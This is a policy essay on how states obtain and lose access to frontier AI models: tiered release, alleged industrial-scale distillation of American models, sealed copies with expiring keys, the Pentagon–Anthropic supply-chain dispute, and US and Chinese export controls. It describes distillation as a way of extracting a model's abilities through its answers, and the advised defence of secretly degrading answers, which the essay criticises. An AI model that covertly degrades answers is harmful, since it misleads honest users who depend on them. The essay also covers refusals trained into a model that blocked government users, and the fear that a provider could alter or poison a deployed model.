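People disagree about whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the French non-profit SaferAI, replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that criminals change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos's argument seems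 stronger for now, at least for abilities well beyond current open models. If attackers can already download a model with the same abilities, withholding a student model only disadvantages defenders such as hospitals.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose a system of tiers between fully open and fully closed. A developer would first have to show how a model performs against specific threats. The stronger the evidence that the model was safe, the more openly the developer could release it. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods. The evidence could be a safety case, which is a structured argument that states exactly what a developer claims and why the tests support it. AISI has been developing safety cases of this kind. A student with its dangerous knowledge removed might qualify for open release while its teacher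 remained available only through an API.

Tiers would work only if all the leading developers accepted them. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons makers, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general tests. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't yet cover open models. A strict American tier could also push recipients towards Chinese models that nobody had tested to the same standard.

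### Distillation without permission

Keeping a model behind an API doesn't stop others from distilling it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

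That quantity of text is plausible. If DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they came to 4 billion tokens, which was enough to produce its strong student models. At $25 per million tokens, that much text would cost $100,000, which a large company could easily afford. But the students started from models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained on trillions of tokens, so copied answers can improve a capable model but can't easily replace the rest of its training.

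Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. For Moonshot it lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the finer claims, such as which American model was used to train which Chinese one, but they don't disprove the central accusation.

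China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, the state-owned Global Times reported (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about using it on models whose owners forbid it.

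The advisory is not binding. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither put the accused companies on its trade blacklist nor issued a broad policy on distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was before Congress, and a month later *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging legislators to pass it. Distillation matters to the government partly because it could undercut US restrictions on selling chips to China, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) explains.

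Providers have made their models harder to copy. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which Zhou says limits how much of Claude's reasoning users can extract. It also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum rate, share information with other providers, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation.

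Honest recipients have reason to worry about that advice. Suppose the ministry opens an account and sends a backlog of a million clinic reports at 1,000 tokens each. The new account would use a billion tokens within days, much as an imitator's would. If the provider quietly made its answers worse in response, the ministry would fill its disease register with errors and have no way of knowing why. A state should insist on a contract that lets the provider refuse suspicious requests or ask about them, but never secretly degrade the answers.

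## What can be taken back, and how quickly?

A provider can stop answering the health ministry's requests within seconds, but it can't take back answers it has already sent or anything else the ministry holds in readable form. What a provider can revoke therefore depends mostly on what it has kept for itself, and how quickly it can do so depends on how often the ministry needs something more from it.

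### Five ways to end access

Closing the account is the quickest way to withdraw access. Once the provider cancels the ministry's key, the next request fails, and any tuned model stops working too. The ministry keeps the register entries it already has, its prompts, and whatever its staff have learned about using such a model. It keeps its training examples only if it stored its own copies. The provider can reopen the account just as quickly, so a mistake may interrupt service for only a few days.

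When a provider retires a base model, every customer loses it, and any adapter built for it becomes useless. Providers usually announce this months in advance. No provider would retire a popular model just to cut off one ministry, but a provider could decline to tune the replacement for that ministry.

Refusing to renew a key can disable only a sealed copy, and only once the old key expires or the machine needs a new one to restart.

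If a provider withholds updates and repairs, the system keeps running at first but loses capacity as chips fail. Suppose the ministry owns 1,000 chips and 5% of them fail each year. Without replacements, it would have about 857 after three years and 774 after five. On a sealed system, though, withholding updates can stop the model much sooner. If the key service refuses machines with outdated firmware, and the ministry can't get the new firmware, the model stops at the next key request. A ministry should check whether its contract allows the provider to withhold firmware that the key service requires.

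Once the ministry has readable weights, the provider can only sue. Meta's Llama licence allows Meta to terminate it after a breach and then requires the user to delete the files, but Meta can't check whether they have. A court order is a real threat to a company with offices and bank accounts in the provider's country, but another state's ministry can plead state immunity. Even if the court rejects that plea because the deal was commercial, seizing a state's property is usually much harder than winning the case.

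| What the recipient has | Main way to end it | When it stops | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Close the account | At the next request | Answers, prompts, skills |
| A tuned model on the provider's machines | Close the account or retire the base | At the next request, or on the retirement date | The same, plus its own copies of the training examples |
| A sealed copy with an outside connection | Shut it down remotely or refuse a key | Within minutes, or when the key expires | Answers and an encrypted file it can't read |
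| A sealed copy with no connection | Let the key expire | On the expiry date, if there is one | The same |
| A standby service from an escrow custodian | The custodian stops the service | When the custodian decides | Answers |
| Weights from escrow, or a distilled model | Sue | Perhaps never | The weights and everything built from them |
| Rented compute | Close the account | Within minutes | Whatever it has downloaded, including weights it trained |
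| Its own chips | Withhold parts and replacements | Over several years | The chips and the models on them |

A state that trains a model on rented chips owns the result, but it may lose the model if the only copy of the weights is on the cloud company's disks when the account closes. A daily backup in the state's own building would prevent that.

### A sealed copy with a 30-day key

Suppose the provider installs a sealed copy whose key expires after 30 days unless the provider renews it. The provider renews the key on 1 March, but the two governments fall out the next day and it decides not to renew again. The ministry can keep using the copy to read clinic reports until 31 March. If the provider had instead caught the ministry using it to look for weaknesses in a neighbour's power grid, the ministry could also keep doing that until 31 March.

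A 30-day key can also leave the ministry with much less than 30 days of access. If the dispute begins on 30 March, the ministry has one day left before the key expires, and a provider that plans the dispute can choose the date. The ministry would do better with a key that the provider renews every day for another 30 days, because it would then have at least 29 days of access left whenever a dispute began.

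In general, if each key lasts *T* days and the provider renews it every *R* days, then

guaranteed service = T − R

longest misuse after the provider decides to stop = T

More frequent renewal narrows the gap between how long the ministry is guaranteed service and how long the provider has to tolerate misuse, but the guarantee can never be the longer of the two. If the renewal interval is fixed, each extra day of guaranteed service allows one more day of misuse.

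| Key lasts | Guaranteed service, with daily renewal | Longest misuse | What an honest ministry could do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | None | 1 day | Very little |
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days | Move its prompts to another provider |
| 30 days | 29 days | 30 days | Outlast a suspension like the one in June 2026 |
| 180 days | 179 days | 180 days | Replace the model throughout a large organisation |

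The times in the misuse column run from the provider's decision to act, but a sealed copy gives the provider little evidence of misuse. If the provider learns of an attack only after 60 days, a ministry with a 30-day key could misuse the model for up to 90 days in all. A seven-day key would reduce this only to 67 days.

A ministry that knows it is about to lose the model could also spend the remaining time copying its behaviour. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, it could collect about 81 billion tokens of answers in 30 days, roughly 20 times as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples probably contained. A quota would limit this. If the ministry normally gets 100,000 register entries a day, at 300 tokens each, it needs 900 million tokens a month. A key that expired after that many tokens would cover a month of normal work and allow far less copying, though it would do little against an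 attacker who needs only a few good answers.

The provider could also set different time limits for different abilities. Without renewal, the sealed program might keep reading clinic reports for 180 days but refuse computer-security work after seven. The ministry's hospitals would get a long guarantee of service, and the provider would risk only a week of the misuse it fears most. This would work only if the program could tell the two kinds of work apart.

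All these designs need a clock or counter that the ministry can't turn back, and a way to preserve its value through a power cut. If the program needs a new key after every restart, the 30-day guarantee lasts only until the next power cut.

### A neutral body with the power to renew

The provider could give a neutral body the power to renew the key. This would be lighter than escrow, because the body would never hold the weights and would only issue short signed messages that extend the key.

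The key would still expire 30 days after its last renewal, but the provider could no longer end the service on its own. The neutral body could keep renewing the key if the provider's government wanted the ministry cut off over a tariff dispute, but stop if the provider produced good evidence of an attack on a power grid. An honest ministry would then keep its service longer than a dishonest one, which a timer alone wouldn't ensure.

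But the body needs time to decide, say 60 days. If it keeps renewing the key until it rules, a guilty ministry keeps the model for up to 90 days. If it stops renewing as soon as the provider complains, an innocent ministry loses the model for at least 30 days. Unless the body rules before the current key runs out, it has to either renew the key or let the ministry lose access while it decides.

Tribunals can work that fast. In British construction disputes, an adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and both sides must comply until a court or arbitrator makes a final ruling. But an unpaid builder can produce invoices, whereas a provider that accuses a ministry of misusing a sealed model may have no logs, so the neutral body would need an agreed way to obtain evidence.

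### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

A recipient can fear a provider's control even if the provider cannot switch the model off. The US Department of Defense has spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over such fears.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on partner companies' platforms. In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

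On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth's department formally designated the company a risk in early March.

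Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

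Anthropic answered that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, or see what anyone asked it. To change the model's behaviour, it said, it would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud companies would test before use. The government offered no evidence against this. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June because that model ran on machines it could control.

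Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two bans and could not directly see how the department used Claude. It had to worry that a customer would do something forbidden without its knowledge, while the department had to worry about the refusals trained into the model and how the next version would behave. Michael also objected to Anthropic's December 2025 offer to let officials phone the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander would have needed a company's permission during an operation.

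Some agencies took much longer than others to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff have to remove each connection separately, and that any replacement needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost so that forces would not lose them during combat. A foreign ministry could reasonably cite those 180 days when negotiating a notice period with an American supplier, since it can't order the supplier to continue service while it looks for a replacement.

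### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the dispute. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other covers "any person" who might manipulate the technology the government buys.

The California court ruled under the first law on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. Michael had written to Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which counted against the department. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, had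 filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The ruling did not end the ban. On 3 September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the second law remained in force. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

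The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) did not rely on a remote switch. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin had found that what was apparently the same dispute amounted to much less. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about the operation, and Dario Amodei had then confirmed that the company had no objection.

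Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

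Lin thought the government's stated reasons looked like a pretext. If that is right, the case is weak evidence of what the Pentagon really feared. Katsas's concerns would still occur to any foreign defence ministry, and they apply even to a sealed copy with no expiry date. A ministry could test the model on its own tasks before signing, and insist on keeping the old version until it had tested the new one. Tests may still miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, which wars tend to produce.

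### Microsoft's pledge to go to court

European customers of American cloud companies worry instead that the US government will order the companies to stop serving them. Microsoft pledged in April 2025 to contest any such order in court. AWS has made a similar commitment, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, who see these promises as an admission that the services remain exposed to American law.

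Anthropic's two cases, both filed on 9 March, suggest how much a supplier's promise to sue would protect a customer. The California court temporarily blocked the designation after 17 days. The appeals court in Washington refused a temporary block after 30 days, and took 200 days to reach its decision even on an accelerated timetable. A customer whose supplier goes to court might therefore get its service back within weeks, after many months, or not at all. A ministry with a 30-day key would have kept its model through a 17-day wait, but would have lost it if service took months to return or never did.

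The pledge also concerns Microsoft's cloud. If Washington sent the order to the developer of a model that runs there, as it did with Anthropic in June, Microsoft might have nothing to contest.

Another Microsoft commitment could be more useful. The company said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court made it suspend service. The partners wouldn't have to win a lawsuit first. However, the code runs a cloud, and a ministry that had lost access to a frontier model would also need the model's weights.

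### What India kept at Tarapur

India's experience with American nuclear fuel shows what can happen when a supplier stops deliveries but its equipment stays. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two reactors that General Electric would build at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India promised to use only American uranium in them. The reactors began commercial operation in 1969.

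In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using plutonium from a different reactor. Four years later the US Congress passed a law that stopped nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. The law allowed a grace period, and in 1980 the Senate let a final consignment go ahead by two votes, so the cut-off came six years after the test that prompted it.

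India still had the reactors, the people who could run them, the fuel already on site, and the spent fuel, which contained plutonium. It lacked fresh enriched uranium. A ministry with its own chips and a sealed model whose key had expired would be in much the same position, except that its equipment would stop on the expiry date, whereas India could run its reactors until the fuel on site ran out.

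The spent fuel gave India some leverage. The 1963 agreement restricted what India could do with it, and Indian officials argued that if the Americans stopped supplying uranium, India would no longer have to respect those restrictions. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the uranium and that the inspections at Tarapur would continue. After France stopped in 1993, India bought fuel from China and later from Russia.

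The reactors kept running after the United States stopped delivering fuel, because other countries were able and willing to sell the same fuel. A recipient of AI is safest if it can switch suppliers in the same way, which is easier if it owns chips than if it relies on a tuned model that runs on only one company's machines.

A recipient of AI access could make an argument like India's about the spent fuel. A state that accepts a training cap in return for access to a frontier model may claim that it is free to train its own once the access ends. A provider that revokes access to punish a small breach could therefore lose the cap as well. The treaty should specify which of the recipient's promises still apply after access ends, and perhaps let another provider step in, as France did.

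### Is ageing a slow form of revocation?

Model weights don't wear out. As Anthropic told the California court, a deployed model can't degrade or change on its own, so a copy from 2026 will answer the same questions equally well in 2036. The copy loses value only in comparison with newer models or when the world changes, so a provider that can't recall it may hope that it soon becomes obsolete.

That comparison matters most where people compete. A defence ministry that uses an old model to protect its networks may face attackers with a much better one. An old model that is good at finding software flaws also becomes less dangerous as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws.

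For other kinds of misuse, a model's age makes little difference. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it will still be able to do so in ten years, because human bodies, unlike software, aren't regularly updated to fix vulnerabilities. A police state that wants to read its citizens' messages needs a model that reads well enough, and that model will work just as well after better ones appear elsewhere. It will also become cheaper to run as computing costs fall.

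The health ministry, too, might be content with an old model. It would have to put new treatment guidelines in the prompt, and the model might not recognise a disease that appeared after its training. But a model that could sort clinic reports in 2026 could probably still sort most of them in 2031. Withholding newer versions would therefore put little pressure on the ministry, though it would put rather more on an army.

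Recalling a model does become less important as it ages, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, getting back the one the provider handed over would achieve almost nothing, since the dangerous ability would still be available, and to more people than before.

A training cap would slow this process, so a leaked copy would stay valuable for longer. A provider that might otherwise have handed over readable weights, expecting them to be unremarkable within a year, would then have good reason to encrypt them and give the key an expiry date.

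## Which of these transfers do export controls restrict?

A provider willing to send the health ministry a model may also need its own government's permission. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. American controls now cover chips much more clearly than models. They no longer list model weights, and lawyers dispute whether they cover online use. China has proposed requiring a licence to deploy its best models abroad, but not for online use.

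### The withdrawn rule on closed weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first put model weights on its control list in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models along with advanced chips. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. BIS also claimed authority over some weights made outside the United States. It warned American cloud companies to be careful about training an advanced model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

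Published weights were exempt because American export rules don't apply to published technology. National Law Review explains that a closed model was also exempt if it had taken less computation to train than the most advanced open model. Publishing a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have raised the threshold for closed models to that figure. A Chinese developer could have loosened an American control by publishing a model trained with enough computation, even an inefficient one. Kimi K2.5 would not have raised the threshold, because it took only about a seventeenth of 10²⁶ operations to train.

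The other exemption was for models built on open ones. A developer who trained an open model further could export the result freely unless the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The billion-token fine-tuning run described earlier is about 40,000 times too small to reach that limit. The distilled student trained from scratch is about 1,700 times below the main threshold if only its own training counts. The rule would therefore have restricted the delivery of a closed frontier model but probably not of a small imitation of it.

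None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

### Was answering a prompt an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two other provisions that Commerce Secretary Lutnick relied on when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The first, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

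The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters imposing licence requirements. These letters typically concern sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick's letter applied to all foreigners, although the regulation he cited concerns only certain countries' intelligence services.

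The letter also departed from what BIS had said about online services. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau published opinions that the use of software on somebody else's server is not an export. The law firm Wiley sets out the conditions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026): the foreign user must not be able to download the software, and must not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary API normally meets all of them. (The secret key that identifies the ministry's account doesn't unlock a copy of the software.)

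Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the objection in more detail. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. Someone who prompts Fable sees its answer but not its weights.

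Commerce's best reply is probably that a user could distill the model from its answers. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good but imperfect, because the American agencies' September report alleges that distillation has already happened on an industrial scale. That is a reason to limit how many answers one customer can collect, but it hardly justifies treating a single clinic summary as an export of the model.

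The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. That might cover detailed help with a weapon, but not most of what a model writes. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

Mayer Brown sees the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, as another sign that Commerce lacked the power it used. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

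Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the procedure too. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. A foreign ministry would particularly want the last answer, because it can't plan around unpublished criteria.

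Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the courts may never rule on it. He wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In that statement he did not concede that online access had never been an export, so Commerce could use the same theory again. A provider that disagreed would probably comply first and argue later, as Anthropic did.

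### Chips that Chinese companies rent

In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the United States already required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre.

A rule in force since 19 November closes much of that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau considers each application individually. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order that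 replaced the older term.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

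At full rated speed, 760 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, and the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Kimi K2.5 in about three months. Real training runs often reach less than half the rated speed, so seven months is a more realistic estimate for Kimi K2.5. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unified whole, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings.

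The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. If a centre in Kenya bought its chips for local hospitals and later began renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, it would need a licence. Centres that were already supplying such companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

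BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American parents are exempt if the sellers report the shipments. A Brazilian hospital group could therefore need a licence for chips that an American company's local subsidiary can buy without one.

BIS made the supply of a chip conditional on who will use it, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is always an export. This gives the United States some control over foreign data centres that have no American owner. According to Wiley, the older opinions on remote access still apply, but more narrowly.

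The rule is less clear about data centres that sell a model's outputs instead of computing power. BIS's summary mentions both training and running advanced models, and the exemption for recommender systems suggests that the bureau thought the rule could otherwise cover some online services. If so, a large API service for Chinese companies might need a licence for its chips even though the model's weights never leave the data centre.

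### China's line between deployment and access

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need official approval. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to the introduction to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

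On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 more technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them related to AI. Prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on China's key sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports. The wider AI controls would apply to top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

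China's proposal covers models containing restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but exempts use through websites, apps and APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese provider could answer the ministry's requests from Beijing without an export licence, but would need one to install the same model on the ministry's premises. In June, Washington restricted both kinds of transfer. The Chinese approach gives foreigners easy access while letting China keep the power to end it, though officials describe the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

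Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the ministry could keep using any Chinese open-weight model it had downloaded. New open-source exports of restricted technology would need a licence, issued through a simplified procedure. Beijing could then delay or refuse the release of a top model, which would affect every state that treats free Chinese models as its fallback. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls on open weights can work only at the right chokepoints. A licence requirement before release is one such chokepoint. The United States might find it harder to introduce one, since American courts have not settled whether the constitution protects weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should take this question into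 account.

China's catalogue of controlled AI technologies is still a draft, but some exporters have had to register transfers in advance since the day it came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

| What the recipient gets | American rules, December 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through an API | No standing control; Commerce claimed the power in June | Exempt |
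| A sealed copy | Licence for the chips in some countries; no list entry for the weights | Licence if the model is restricted |
| Readable weights of a closed model | No list entry | Licence if the model is restricted |
| Weights already published | Exempt | Exempt |
| Rented chips | Licence for the data centre's chips if Chinese companies use more than the threshold | Some cluster technology restricted |
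| Its own chips | Licence in some countries, and for Chinese-owned companies everywhere | Some cluster technology restricted |

### One sealed copy in Brazil

Suppose Brazil's health ministry buys 500 H100s and an American provider installs a sealed copy of its newest model on them. The provider sends the encrypted weights from the United States, then sends the protected program the decryption key and renews that key every month.

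*The chips* are clearly an export, and the seller needs a licence because the building is in Brazil. It might not need one if the building were in a country outside the groups on BIS's list. The threshold for supplying Chinese companies doesn't matter, since 500 H100s total only about 7.9 million units. If an American cloud company kept the machines and ran them itself, as AWS does in its AI Factories, the exemption for companies with American parents might apply. That depends on whether the recipient or end user of the chips is the cloud company or the ministry that uses them every day. The rule's drafters probably had more conventional data centres in mind.

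*The weights* are harder to classify. The January 2025 rule would have covered them if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, but that entry is no longer on the control list. An exporter can usually send an unlisted item to a country like Brazil without a licence, unless the government objects to a particular user or use.

If Commerce did send the provider another letter like the one in June, encryption would complicate the argument. Since 2016 the American regulations have excluded properly encrypted software and technology from the definition of an export, as long as nobody deliberately stores them in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Supplying the key can require the same permission as supplying the contents if the sender knows that the key will release them. But in a sealed deployment the key goes to a program, and no Brazilian official reads the weights. The regulations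 were meant for documents and software that people receive and open, and they don't directly address a file that someone can use but not read.

Commerce would still have a better case than it had against API access. The provider would have sent a complete working copy out of the country, so it couldn't argue, as cloud companies do, that the software had stayed on its server.

*The service* is the part most exposed to later policy changes. A monthly key might count as a fresh transfer, especially since BIS's older opinions protected remote use only when the foreign user received no licence key. If it does, Commerce could end the ministry's access by forbidding the next renewal, without declaring the original delivery illegal. Updates and repairs raise the same problem, because each one sends new software abroad. A copy with no expiry date would need no monthly key, but any restricted update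 would still need an export licence.

A Chinese provider that installed its model on the same chips would face both Chinese and American export controls. China's draft would treat the installation as deployment abroad if the model were restricted. The draft's exemption for online access presumably wouldn't apply just because the ministry's staff used a web page to reach their on-site copy. The seller would still need an American licence for the Nvidia chips.

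With 1,000 H100s instead of 500, the deployment would also exceed the American threshold if running a Chinese company's model counted as supplying computing power "to or for" that company. The ministry gets the answers, so the natural reading is that the computing power is for Brazil. That reading is weaker if the Chinese company operates the machines and is paid for each answer.

In a related case, a Chinese provider may want to serve Brazilian customers through an API that runs in São Paulo, to make answers faster or keep data in the country. Press accounts of the Chinese draft leave it unclear whether this would be exempt. The draft exempts online access, which is all the customers would have, but the exemption doesn't cover deploying weights abroad, as the provider would have done.

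### The American programme for complete AI packages

The United States also promotes the export of AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package combines chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Proposals that the government selects can get federal help such as loans and loan guarantees.

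The order requires a package to include models but doesn't specify the form of access. A group could apparently meet that requirement with an API, a sealed copy or an open-weight model, and each would give the buyer very different powers. The order also requires every package to comply with export controls, so a selected package may still need a licence, and Commerce could still send another letter. A state that buys a package would need to negotiate the form of access itself and ask for a licence that covers later keys and updates as well as the first delivery.

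## Which arrangement suits which recipient?

The best option for a state depends on what it needs, what it can run and how much the provider trusts it. The ratings below and the choices in the three cases that follow are judgements rather than the findings of any study. Someone less worried about theft, for example, would rate the sealed copy higher.

| Option | What can the recipient change? | Does it work without the provider's consent? | What could spread? | Can the provider withdraw it? | Can the provider detect misuse? |
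|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Little: only its prompts and documents | No: the provider answers every request | Little: answers can train an imitation, but the weights stay put | Yes, within seconds | Often: it has the logs |
| Fine-tuning service | Some: behaviour, mostly of older models | No: an adapter needs its base model | A little more: tuning can weaken safeguards | Yes, within seconds | Often: it also sees the training data |
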